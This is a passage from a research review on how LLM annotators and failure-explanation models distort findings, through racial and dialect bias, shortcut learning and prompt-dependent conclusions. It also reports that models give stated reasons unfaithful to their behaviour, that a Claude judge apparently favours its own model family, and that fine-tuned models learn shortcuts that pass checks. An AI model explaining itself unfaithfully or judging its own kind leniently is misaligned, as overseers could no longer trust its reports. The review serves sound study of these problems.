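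An inserted fault must also work like a natural one. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) distinguishes between leaving a model to work unaided and putting a wrong intermediate answer into its prompt, which tests how it reasons from a false premise. This distinction matters when testing a stated reason such as "Logical Consistency Error", another of Yang's categories. Adding a logical error to a model's reasoning will often produce a wrong answer, but that doesn't show how often the model makes such errors unaided. "Area Calculation" is easy to add to a problem, but it mostly describes where the model fails rather than why.

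A more direct test is to fix the supposed cause of a single failure. In *DoVer*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o diagnosed failures by teams of AI agents and proposed a changed plan or instruction. The system then resumed three times from the point where the change was made. A diagnosis counted as validated if at least two runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents usually carried out the change but made little or no progress.

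On 63 attempts at easier tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants, 35% of the diagnoses were validated, 24% refuted and 13% partly validated. The rest were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the change. In one refuted case, GPT-4o's diagnosis was that an agent had failed to find a file, but the agent had already opened it.

Even a successful fix doesn't prove the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues found that several changes could each repair the same failure, and an agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck. Resuming the agent from the same point without any change would show how often it succeeds by luck.

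### Explanations that predict new failures

An explanation that doesn't give the real cause of an error can still be useful if it predicts new failures. If the medical model also fails on most other questions about similar drugs, a hospital can use the category "Drug confusion" to decide which answers to check.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide some of the best evidence for this reply. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted the tested model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

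gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 5 / 20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about the models' behaviour. But about 6% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was that it avoided taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women changed places.

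Mayne and colleagues treat an explanation's predictive value as a test of its faithfulness. However, explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer improved predictions almost as much, with gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The small difference may reflect self-knowledge, as the researchers argue. But most of the gain didn't require self-knowledge, which suggests that an explanation can predict behaviour without describing the process behind it.

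Herrewijnen and colleagues object that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems right for repairing a classifier, since training it on drug names won't remove a preference for option A. But the objection seems too strong for deciding which answers to check, provided that the predictions hold on new cases.

Predictions about failures need a stricter test than the one Mayne and colleagues used, which covered both right and wrong answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test can go wrong. Predictors guessed a classifier's labels on a set of texts, half of which it had labelled correctly. On several datasets they were right more than 70% of the time without seeing any explanations or any of the classifier's earlier labels, and explanations added little to their accuracy. They apparently did this by solving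 the task themselves and making some of the same mistakes as the classifier.

*FailureScope* (2026) tested predictions of failure on models it had not used to build its taxonomy. Its best method ranked a failed task above a successful one 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote. But that method apparently relied on the record of the most similar model, so the result is stronger evidence that models share patterns of failure than that any stated reason explains them.

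To show that failure explanations are useful, a researcher could finalise the explanations and then collect new items, about half of which the system gets wrong. One group of predictors would see the system's past errors, another would see the same errors with their explanations, and a third would see them with explanations taken from other errors. The second group would have to predict the new failures better than both other groups. The researcher should also report results by topic, because in Stringham and colleagues' user study most people improved overall but became much worse at predicting failures on some subjects.

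## When labels depend on names, groups or the model's own training

In the experiments above, irrelevant labels and dates changed judges' verdicts. In ordinary annotation, the irrelevant detail is often part of the text, such as a person's name or dialect. If an annotator model's mistakes depend on such a detail, a researcher who compares groups of people may report the model's bias as a difference between the groups.

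### The same text with a different name or dialect

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. The two experiments produced more than 4 million yes-or-no judgements.

The names experiment used 211 short introductions with a gap for a first name. After the greeting, one reads "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg filled the gap with a name associated with White, Black, Asian, Arab or Hispanic people and kept every other word the same. He then asked the models whether a description from a list of 39, such as "aggressive" or "hireable", was more likely than not to be true of the person.

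For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 35 texts in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. The two versions of each text differed in grammar but had the same content.

The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers across the models. The last column gives the number of models whose change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

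| Change in the text | Description | Change in "yes" answers (percentage points) | Models with a change in this direction | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White to Black name | Aggressive | +1.2 | 18 of 19 | 1 |
| White to Black name | Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 18 of 19 | 7 |
| White to Asian name | Intelligent | +4.3 | 17 of 19 | 4 |
| White to Asian name | Confident | −3.6 | 18 of 19 | 3 |
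| White to Arab name | Hireable | +7.6 | 19 of 19 | 12 |
| Standard English to AAVE | Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 | 19 |
| Standard English to AAVE | Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 | 19 |
| Standard English to AAVE | Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 | 14 |
| Standard English to AAVE | Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 | 9 |

The result for aggression is small but very consistent across models. If each model were equally likely to lean either way, at least 18 of 19 would lean this way about once in 26,000 tries. But the models all read the same introductions and names, so something peculiar to those names could have shifted them all in the same direction. For example, the Black names include Bessie, Hattie and Earnestine, which may also suggest an older person.

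Suppose a model labels 5% of texts with White names "aggressive" and 6.2% of otherwise identical texts with Black names. That shift adds about 12 "aggressive" labels per 1,000 texts. It would not be statistically significant with 500 texts per group, but it would be with 3,000. A researcher who checked 200 labels by hand would probably miss it, since it would affect only two or three of them.

The effects may also differ in ordinary texts. Törnberg removed any wording relevant to the descriptions, so the models had little except the name to base their answers on. The name might have less influence when a text contains clear evidence of aggression.

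The dialect effects are large enough to dominate a study's results. If 100 texts were written in both AAVE and standard English, about 77 fewer would be labelled professional in AAVE. Some of this may reflect how people use the phrase "professional tone", and Törnberg had no human raters label the same texts. But nothing in the introductions concerned crime, so that usage can't explain why Llama 4 Maverick answered yes to the question about prison for 22% of the AAVE introductions and none of the standard English ones.

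All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average, but all 19 rated AAVE speakers as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against the kind of hiring bias that is easiest to audit, while leaving other biases largely unchanged. The experiments didn't vary the training, so this remains a hypothesis. An audit that only swapped names on job applications would have missed the much larger bias against AAVE speakers.

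Agreement between models doesn't rule out this kind of bias either. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) found that four models agreed closely when they evaluated statements without a named source, but all four gave the statements lower scores when they were attributed to Chinese people.

### Opposite errors on the same tweets

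Törnberg's models mostly leaned the same way, but annotator models can also err in opposite directions. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three open-weight chat models with 7 billion parameters each: Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each model labelled tweets for six tasks under four prompts, giving 72 combinations of model, task and prompt.

One task was to identify hate speech in 500 tweets, 215 of which human annotators had labelled as hateful. The counts below are calculated from the error rates Kotte reports for the simplest prompt.

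| Model | Hateful tweets missed (of 215) | Other tweets wrongly flagged (of 285) | Estimated share of hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 68 | 68 | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 11 | 172 | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 | 152 | 70.6% |

The human labels also give a share of 43.0%, so Zephyr's estimate is correct. But Zephyr mislabelled 136 of the 500 tweets, and its total is correct only because it made equal numbers of mistakes in each direction. By the formula for distorted counts given earlier, the same error rates would turn a true share of 10% into an estimate of about 28%. A researcher who tested Zephyr on these tweets and then used it on a less hateful collection would therefore overestimate the share of hateful tweets.

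On offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. Mistral missed 31.2% and wrongly flagged 16.5%, while Qwen2.5 missed 26.3% and wrongly flagged 18.1%. Kotte describes Zephyr as lenient and the other two as overcorrecting, but "overcorrecting" fits only their results on hate speech. So a model's error rates on one task are a poor guide to its errors on another, even when the tasks seem closely related.

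On a third task, all three models underestimated the share of tweets opposed to abortion. Human annotators had labelled 67.5% of the 280 tweets as opposed, while Zephyr's estimate was 27.9% and the other two models' estimates were both 43.9%. The estimates were too low because all three models labelled too many tweets as having no clear position. Averaging the three estimates would not have corrected this.

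Kotte suspects the errors come from the later stages of training, which teach a chat model to give responses that people prefer. A model might learn to avoid unpleasant labels, or to apply them too readily so as not to seem permissive. This is plausible, but the three models differ in several other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

These are small, older models, but newer ones also have biases. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human raters of hate speech. It used a statistical model that separates how hateful a comment is from how readily a rater calls comments hateful. All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median human rater.

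The threshold also depended on the group that a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol examined 126 combinations of model and target group and found significant differences in 82. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected from their general strictness, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A study that used these labels to compare how much abuse the two groups receive would partly measure the model's thresholds.

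### The most accurate annotator

To make a model label more as people do, researchers can train it on human labels, but this may also create new errors. Chatterjee (2026) suggests this in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, a student workshop paper from a computational linguistics conference. The study used 1,265 news articles that experts at AllSides, a website that rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right.

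Chatterjee compared the experts' labels with those of three annotator models. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 50.07 out of 100, and Llama 3.3 70B had 54.61. After fine-tuning on 2,000 articles labelled by AllSides, GPT-4o-mini reached 72.48.

Chatterjee next tested whether an article's sentiment towards its topics, such as a favourable tone towards Trump, affected its label. Llama 3.3 70B scored the sentiment, with topics that often appear together treated as a group. Chatterjee then used double machine learning to predict the sentiment and the ideology label from the topics present, and to test whether the parts that the topics didn't explain were related. This removes links that arise only because some topics are often covered in a certain tone and by a certain kind of outlet.

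The table shows the estimated shift in the label for each one-unit increase in positive sentiment. A shift of 1 would be a full step to the right, such as from left to centre. Asterisks mark statistically significant results. The other five topic groups had no significant results.

| Topics | Experts | GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | −0.014 | −0.015* | −0.013 | 0.000 |
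| Social issues | +0.011 | −0.004 | −0.023* | −0.007 |
| Foreign affairs and climate | −0.014 | −0.006 | −0.013* | +0.002 |
| Trump's presidency | −0.017 | +0.003 | +0.018* | +0.007 |

The paper's abstract describes the fine-tuned model as the only annotator with significant effects for groups of topics, but the table also shows one for the original GPT-4o-mini. The experts' labels had none. Chatterjee attributes the fine-tuned model's effects to a shortcut it learned. If training articles that are warm towards Trump are usually labelled "right", the model can often predict the label from the tone alone. The shortcut works well on new articles from the same source, so it raises the F1 score even if the experts relied on something else.

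The evidence for this is suggestive at best. On foreign affairs and climate, the estimates for the experts and the fine-tuned model are almost the same, although only one is significant. Nine groups of topics and four sets of labels give 36 results, of which about two would be significant by chance and four were. The result for social issues is based on only 22 articles.

The best evidence concerns Trump's presidency, which appeared in 691 articles. On this topic, the fine-tuned model's labels shifted in the opposite direction from the experts'. But Chatterjee reports no direct test of the difference between them, and acknowledges that the sample may have been too small to detect effects in the experts' labels.

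### How accuracy can hide a false relationship

An accuracy score could not have ruled out that Chatterjee's model learned this shortcut. Suppose people label 100 favourable and 100 critical articles about a president. They label half of each group as right-leaning and half as left-leaning, so tone and ideology are unrelated. Two annotator models then label the same articles.

| Labels from | Favourable articles labelled right | Critical articles labelled right | Accuracy |
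|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | – |
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| Model B | 70 | 30 | 80% |

Model A makes ten mistakes in each direction in both groups, so the mistakes cancel out within each group. Model B wrongly labels 20 favourable articles as right-leaning and 20 critical ones as left-leaning. Both models have an F1 score of 0.8 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.6 with the human labels, and label 100 articles as right-leaning overall.

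Yet a researcher using Model B's labels would report that favourable articles are 40 percentage points more likely than critical ones to lean right. Checking accuracy separately for the two groups would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% in both. The researcher would have to suspect that tone matters, then check which way the mistakes go in each group.

### Human annotators are biased too

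Most of these comparisons use human labels as the standard, but people also respond to irrelevant cues. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated an earlier experiment in which ten people judged whether 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos were positive or negative about immigration. Each statement came with a randomly chosen party's name or none.

People rated the same statements more positively when they seemed to come from the Greens, and more negatively when they seemed to come from the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two centrist parties had no clear effect. Ratings from four OpenAI and Meta models shifted in the same directions, but the centrist names also affected them.

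Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence models more than people. In their comparable analyses, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 percentage points for people and by about 46 for models. But the models' figure was only 13.9 points in an analysis that didn't adjust for differences between statements. So the models' response to centrist parties is stronger evidence that models and people differ than the size of the effect is.

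Human labels for hate speech also depend on who gives them and how they are collected. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found that labels varied with the annotator's first language and with whether the questions appeared on one screen or two. Annotators also became slightly less likely to label statements as hateful or offensive as they worked through the task. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found widespread human biases related to the targets of hate speech. Models told to adopt a persona were also biased, but in significantly different ways.

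The results on target groups are hard to interpret because Sachdeva and Boudol measured the models against a scale based on human ratings. If people tend to overlook abuse of Muslims, a fairer annotator would appear too ready to flag it.

A model's bias can still do harm even though people are biased too. Annotators with different backgrounds may partly offset one another's biases, while a single model applies the same tendency to every text. But a model's bias is easier to measure, because a researcher can give the model the same text under two names in separate sessions, while a person might remember the first version.

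### What this could mean for failure explanations

None of these experiments varied a name or dialect while an annotator model sorted failure explanations, so their relevance to that task is an inference. Suppose an annotator model labels each of a customer-service chatbot's wrong answers as either "unclear request" or "misunderstood request". If the annotator model treats AAVE as less clear, it will label more of the failures on AAVE messages "unclear request". The developer would then blame the customers' writing for the chatbot's errors.

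Törnberg's results suggest that dialect is a more serious risk here than names, since a shift of one or two points would rarely change which category is largest. A developer could test for the problem by rewriting the messages in standard English, keeping the chatbot's answers the same, and checking whether the categories change.

In the closest existing test, *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models give feedback on the same 600 school essays with and without a sentence about the student. When the prompt stated that the student was an English language learner, the comments used words like "spelling", "verb" and "tense" more often, and words like "evidence" and "counterargument" less often. Anyone counting the problems named in these comments might conclude that English learners made more language errors and fewer errors of argument, even though the essays were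 identical.

However, the models were told to give feedback that would best address the student's needs, so they may have been following instructions. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects, much as in Törnberg's experiment. Tan and colleagues also cite research showing that teachers give minority students more praise and less substantive criticism, so human feedback may have the same problem.

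*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) provides direct evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model shortcuts for diagnosing failures. It used 311 records of an AI agent playing a text game, each with one deliberately inserted error. The task was to identify the faulty step. In all but one record, the agent's written reasoning happened to stop right after that step.

Two small models fine-tuned on these labels found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error unchanged. Accuracy fell by 98 to 99 percentage points for the fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 31 to 36 points for the one with 8 billion. Models without fine-tuning lost at most 9 points. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than Chatterjee's comparison, because Xu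 and Gao changed the cue itself.

Models without such fine-tuning can still disagree about who is at fault. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a Claude model judged the same 334 discrepancies between published social-science results and AI agents' attempts to reproduce them. The agents were seven combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The combination that used Anthropic's Claude Code was the only one for which the Claude judge attributed a smaller share of discrepancies to the agent than GPT-5.4 did. Claude may have been too lenient towards its own family of models, or GPT-5.4 too harsh towards a competitor's.

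## How the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusion

Two annotator models can make different mistakes on the same texts, so a study's result can depend on which model the researcher picked. It can also depend on the wording of the prompt, the model's settings and the rule for turning its output into labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. The paper came out in September 2025 and was revised a month later, so its scores describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

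In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2026) ask whether trying different prompts is the new form of p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses of the same data until one gives a statistically significant result.

### Testing each hypothesis with human and model labels

Baumann and colleagues collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science studies. One task was to decide whether sentences from British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing, and others concerned humour, politeness and hate speech. They had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which gave 13 million labels. The models ranged from one with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o.

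Each of their 2,361 hypotheses compares two groups of texts. For example, a hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The researchers tested each hypothesis with the human labels and treated that result as the truth. They then tested it again with the labels from each setup, meaning a particular model with a particular prompt. They counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.05, which roughly means that chance alone would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time.

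A setup could then go wrong in four ways. The table gives the rate of each for the best model, one of the smallest models, and labels assigned at random.

| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False effect: a significant difference where the human labels show none | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Missed effect: no significant difference where the human labels show one | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
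| Wrong sign: a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Wrong size: average deviation from the human estimate when the direction is right | 40.5% | 77.1% | – |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

False effects are a share of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, while missed effects and wrong signs are shares of the hypotheses with one. The overall risk gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight and ignores errors of size:

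overall risk = (false effects + missed effects + wrong signs) / 2

The paper reports that the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses. This figure is the average of two error rates, which for GPT-4o are 26% when there is no effect and 36% when there is one. The smallest models led to wrong conclusions for about 50% of hypotheses, which is hardly better than random labels.

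Random labels produced few false effects because they were unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o produced three times as many, which suggests that its mistakes often differed between the groups. Even when GPT-4o found a real effect in the right direction, its estimate was within 10% of the human estimate only 2.7% of the time.

The risk also varied between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. It could be high even when accuracy was high. On one task based on children's essays, a setup with an F1 score of 0.93 had a risk of 50%.

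### Accidental errors and deliberate selection

These rates apply to an honest researcher who picks one reasonable setup and accepts the result. Someone who wants a particular result can try many setups and publish the one that gives it. At least one setup gave a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference. Among the hypotheses with a real effect, at least one setup hid it for 98.1% and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could produce a false effect in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

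The number of attempts partly explains the 94.4% figure. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 setups. A researcher who ran 90 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false effect, would get at least one false effect 99% of the time. But the setups aren't independent, since they all label the same texts, and 90 perfect annotators would all give the same answer. The 94.4% therefore reflects real disagreement between setups, though it applies to a researcher willing to try dozens of them.

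Readers would find such selection hard to detect, because the published setup may look sensible. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) point out in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that nobody expects researchers to report every prompt they tried.

### Why prompts can matter little on average

Baumann and colleagues also used a regression to find what predicts a wrong conclusion. The most important factor was whether the original analysis had found a significant difference. The regression explained only 15.4% of the total variation. The task accounted for 20.8% of that explained portion, the annotator model's F1 score for 7.7% (about 1.2% of the total variation), and the prompt for less than 1%.

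Prompts explain little in the regression, even though changing them makes manipulation easy. The regression included only two features of a prompt, whether it contained worked examples and how detailed it was. Two paraphrases with the same features counted as the same prompt, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of wording. Elsewhere in the paper, the best and worst prompts for the same model differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average.

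Even a complete measure might show that prompts matter little on average. Suppose a researcher tests ten hypotheses with no real effect, using five prompts. The first prompt gives a false effect on hypotheses 1 and 2, the second on 3 and 4, and so on. Every prompt is wrong 20% of the time, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in risk, and an honest researcher gains nothing by looking for the safest one. But because one of the five prompts gives a false effect on each hypothesis, a dishonest researcher can get any of the ten false effects by trying them all.

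### Conclusions that change at p = 0.05

Wrong conclusions were most common near the significance threshold. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels gave a false effect close to 70% of the time. In a reply titled *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card objects that this has more to do with the threshold than with language models. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and a model's labels give 0.04, this counts as a false effect, although the two estimates may be almost the same.

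In the paper's appendix, Baumann and colleagues tested for each hypothesis whether the estimate from the model's labels differed significantly from the human one. It did in 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model. In the other 34% to 42%, the difference was not significant, so many of those estimates may have been close to the human ones. The 31% figure therefore probably overestimates how often a model's labels would seriously mislead a researcher.

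Closeness to the threshold doesn't explain all the errors. Error rates stayed substantial when the p-value was far from 0.05, and some strong effects disappeared or changed direction. A p-value near 0.05 is still a useful warning because a researcher can see it without human labels.

### Whether the hypotheses were realistic

Just under half of the hypotheses used information that came with the datasets, such as an author's gender or party. The researchers generated the rest automatically by splitting the texts by length, by whether they contained a certain word, or at random. Card finds some of these poorly motivated, and adds that a text's length or a particular word may influence the model's label. In that case the model's mistakes will differ between the groups, which could inflate the error rates.

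Card would have liked more analysis of the random splits, where any significant difference must be due to chance. Testing a single setup on them would reveal little. If a model sees only the text, its annotations can't depend on which random group the text is in, so even a terrible annotator would produce false effects only about 5% of the time. Random splits would be more useful for measuring deliberate selection, because they would show how often someone could find a false effect by trying many setups.

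Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, tested hypotheses from two published studies. The first was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which trained people had scored the children's essays. With the human scores, the programme had an effect of 0.44. When Yang and Wang had eight models score the essays instead, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Every model's scores supported the conclusion that the programme worked, but showed a smaller effect. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the closest estimate of the effect.

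The second study had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than with bad. With human labels, the difference in probability was about 0.24. Some of the eight models reproduced this, but Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B gave the opposite result. gpt-oss-120b reproduced the original finding, and its labels differed from Gemma's on half of the news items. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also found that changing the annotator could reverse the direction of a result.

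The two reanalyses show that the problem isn't confined to artificial hypotheses, but they are too few to show how common such reversals are. The contrast between them is plausible because a detailed rubric guided the essay scores, whereas deciding whether a news item attributes an event to officials requires much more interpretation.

### Human labels as the truth

When a model's labels and the human labels lead to different conclusions, Baumann and colleagues always count the model as wrong. Card notes that a good model may sometimes be more reliable than the crowdworkers or students who labelled the original data. To make the human labels more trustworthy, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but this probably also made the tasks easier than they would be in practice.

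Removing those texts weakens another of the paper's findings, that the risk is unrelated to how well human annotators agree. After the removal, only five of the tasks with a known agreement score had less than perfect agreement, which is too little variation to detect a relationship.

The comparison is also uneven, because it sets 18 models against one set of human labels. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera make this objection to earlier work that tested several models but only one pool of crowdworkers. A second team of coders would label some texts differently from the first, and some conclusions would change. The study doesn't report how often this happens, which would be a natural baseline for the 31%. It therefore shows that replacing human labels with a model's often changes the conclusion, but not how much more often than replacing one team of people with another.

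Human labels can also be influenced by a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which 350 crowdworkers labelled texts, some of them with a model's suggestions in view. People often adopted the suggestions, and models scored better when judged against the resulting labels. A researcher who wants to check an annotator model should therefore have people label the texts without seeing its answers.

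### Comparing 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a human-labelled sample to reduce the risk. The methods differed in which texts people labelled, which annotator model the researcher used, and what the researcher did with the human labels. The last choice mattered most:

- A researcher who used 100 human labels and no model labels got false effects about 10% of the time.
- Mixing human labels with model labels, without any correction, gave false effects 30% to 38% of the time.
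- Statistical corrections, which use the human labels to estimate and remove the model's errors, brought false effects down to about the level of human labels alone. But they raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix.

With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20%, the best result on average. Choosing the texts for humans to label strategically instead of at random made little difference. Picking the model that did best on the human-labelled sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points.

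The 10% for human labels alone is less impressive than it sounds. Random labels did slightly better, at 8%, because a test that rarely finds a difference also rarely reports a false one. A hundred human labels can likewise keep false claims rare but miss many real differences. Suppose a category covers 30% of the texts in one group and 20% in another. With 50 human labels per group, a standard test would detect the difference only about 21% of the time, compared with about 96% with 500 per group.

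The comparison also favours human labels by design. Because the study treats them as the truth, a human-labelled sample can be misleading only because it is small, while model labels can also be wrong. A researcher who collected new human labels would have to deal with both sampling error and wrong labels.

Card was surprised that the corrections did poorly, since in theory they should usually do better than the same human labels alone. He suspects that a few unusual cases may be distorting the average. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera agree that corrections make estimates less precise, but report that combining several open-weight models recovers much of the lost precision.

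### Limiting the freedom to choose

None of these methods stops a researcher from trying many setups and reporting only one. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models, prompts and tests before they begin (preregistration) and report the results from every setup they try. Card doubts that anyone could list all the reasonable setups, but even a handful chosen in advance would make selective reporting harder.

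*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which researchers commit to an analysis using a model that doesn't exist yet. Because they can't run the model, they can't adjust the prompt to get the result they want. In the paper's test, six of seven setups that had given wrong conclusions on an existing model no longer did so on the first eligible model released afterwards. The test was small, and the rule mainly guards against deliberate selection. An honest researcher could follow it and still get a wrong answer if the new model's errors differ between the groups.

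*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) suggests labelling each text with several prompts and taking a majority vote. Voting should reduce the influence of any one prompt's wording, but it can't remove a mistake the model makes with most of the prompts.

### The case for using annotator models

Most researchers who have written about using language models for annotation favour it. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to early 2025 that tested language models on social science tasks or gave advice about using them. Of these, 85 recommended using them for annotation, at least under some conditions, and eight advised against it. However, 48 of the 85 did not address how to validate the model, and only a handful of the 93 mentioned the risk that Baumann and colleagues measured, which is that annotation errors could lead to false conclusions.

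The clearest argument for labelling with a language model is cost. Baumann and colleagues spent about $520 to label roughly 145,000 texts with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using several prompts for each text. Few research groups could pay people to read that much. Without a model, many would have to study a small sample and miss most of the smaller effects, or not do the study at all.

The best choice also depends on which mistake would be worse. A developer looking for problems can tolerate false effects, because a closer look will usually expose them, whereas a missed problem may stay hidden. For this purpose, Baumann and colleagues recommend combining human labels with uncorrected model labels. When they had very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model also reduced the overall risk of error. Their advice to use human labels alone applies mainly to researchers who can collect many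 of them or who want to announce a new finding.

Newer models may also make fewer errors, since the more capable models in the study generally had a lower risk. But the gains shrank as the models grew. Going from the 1-billion to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the risk by 13.7 percentage points, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion lowered it by only 5 points.

### Claims that one model misreads more than another

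The claim "model A fails by misreading the question more often than model B" has the same form as the hypotheses in the study. It compares two groups, A's failures and B's failures, and the label is whether the annotator model categorises a failure as "misreading". All four errors are therefore possible, including the wrong sign, where B actually misreads more often.

A simulation by Yang and Wang shows that a model's accuracy in labelling data does little to guarantee that a study's conclusion is correct. They imagined a drug trial in which an annotator model reads 10,000 patient records and labels those that mention a bad reaction. About 50% of patients on the new drug had a bad reaction, compared with about 30% on the old drug. The accuracy figures below are theirs, and the shares follow approximately from the error rates they chose.

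| Annotator | Accuracy | New drug | Old drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Mislabels 15% of records at random | 85.0% | 50% | 36% | 14 points |
| Misses mostly reactions to the new drug | 93.6% | 38% | 30% | 8 points |
| Misses mostly reactions to the old drug | 93.8% | 49% | 21% | 27 points |

The random annotator also distorts the result by making the groups look more alike. Its result is still closer to the truth than the other two, even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes.

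If the new drug's patients stand for A's failures and the reactions stand for misreadings, two annotator models with almost the same accuracy would put A's misreading rate 8 and 27 points above B's. The 8-point gap would come from the annotator that misses mostly A's misreadings. If it missed 45% of them instead of 25%, it would show A misreading less often than B, though its accuracy would still be about 89%.

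Failure analysis gives the researcher further choices. In the social science tasks the categories came with the data, but in failure analysis an interpreter model often creates them, and the researcher can merge or split them before counting. A long taxonomy also allows many comparisons. If A and B fail in exactly the same ways, 17 independent comparisons at the 5% level would still give at least one significant difference 58% of the time. Category shares aren't independent, since they add up to 100%, but someone who reports only the most striking category has a similar number of chances to find a spurious difference.

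A researcher who wants to claim that system A misreads more than system B could fix the taxonomy, annotator model and prompt before seeing any counts by system, then repeat the labelling with a few other models and prompts. If the result holds every time, it is less likely to be an accident of one setup. The annotator models could still share a bias. To check for that, people would need to label a random sample of failures from each system without knowing which system produced them.

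## Replacing the interpreter model with rules: spaCy and the essay-grading study

Researchers can avoid choosing a model and prompt by sorting explanations with a rule-based tool instead of a language model. Such a tool labels text using explicit patterns that a person can read, and the same version always gives the same output for the same input. But someone still has to write the patterns, and the explanations have to match them.

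In *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, Kundu and Barbosa (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (which they call ChatGPT) and Meta's Llama 2 grade essays by school students and explain the grades. They then used patterns to find the explanations that mentioned language mistakes. The explanations justify grades rather than classifier errors, but the sorting task is the same. Many of the grades also look like errors by human standards. On one task, people gave the essays an average of 4.26 out of 6, while ChatGPT gave them 1.90.

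### How spaCy finds a pattern

Kundu and Barbosa used spaCy, a free software library for processing text. It first splits a text into words and punctuation marks, called tokens, using written rules and lists of exceptions for each language. A trained statistical model then predicts each token's part of speech and produces a dependency parse, a tree showing which word each word depends on and how the two are grammatically related.

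One of the paper's example sentences is "There are grammatical and spelling mistakes in the essay". Its parse looks roughly like this:

| Word | Part of speech | Governing word | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| There | pronoun | are | placeholder subject |
| are | verb | – | top of the tree |
| grammatical | adjective | mistakes | modifier |
| and | conjunction | grammatical | joining word |
| spelling | noun | grammatical | joined item |
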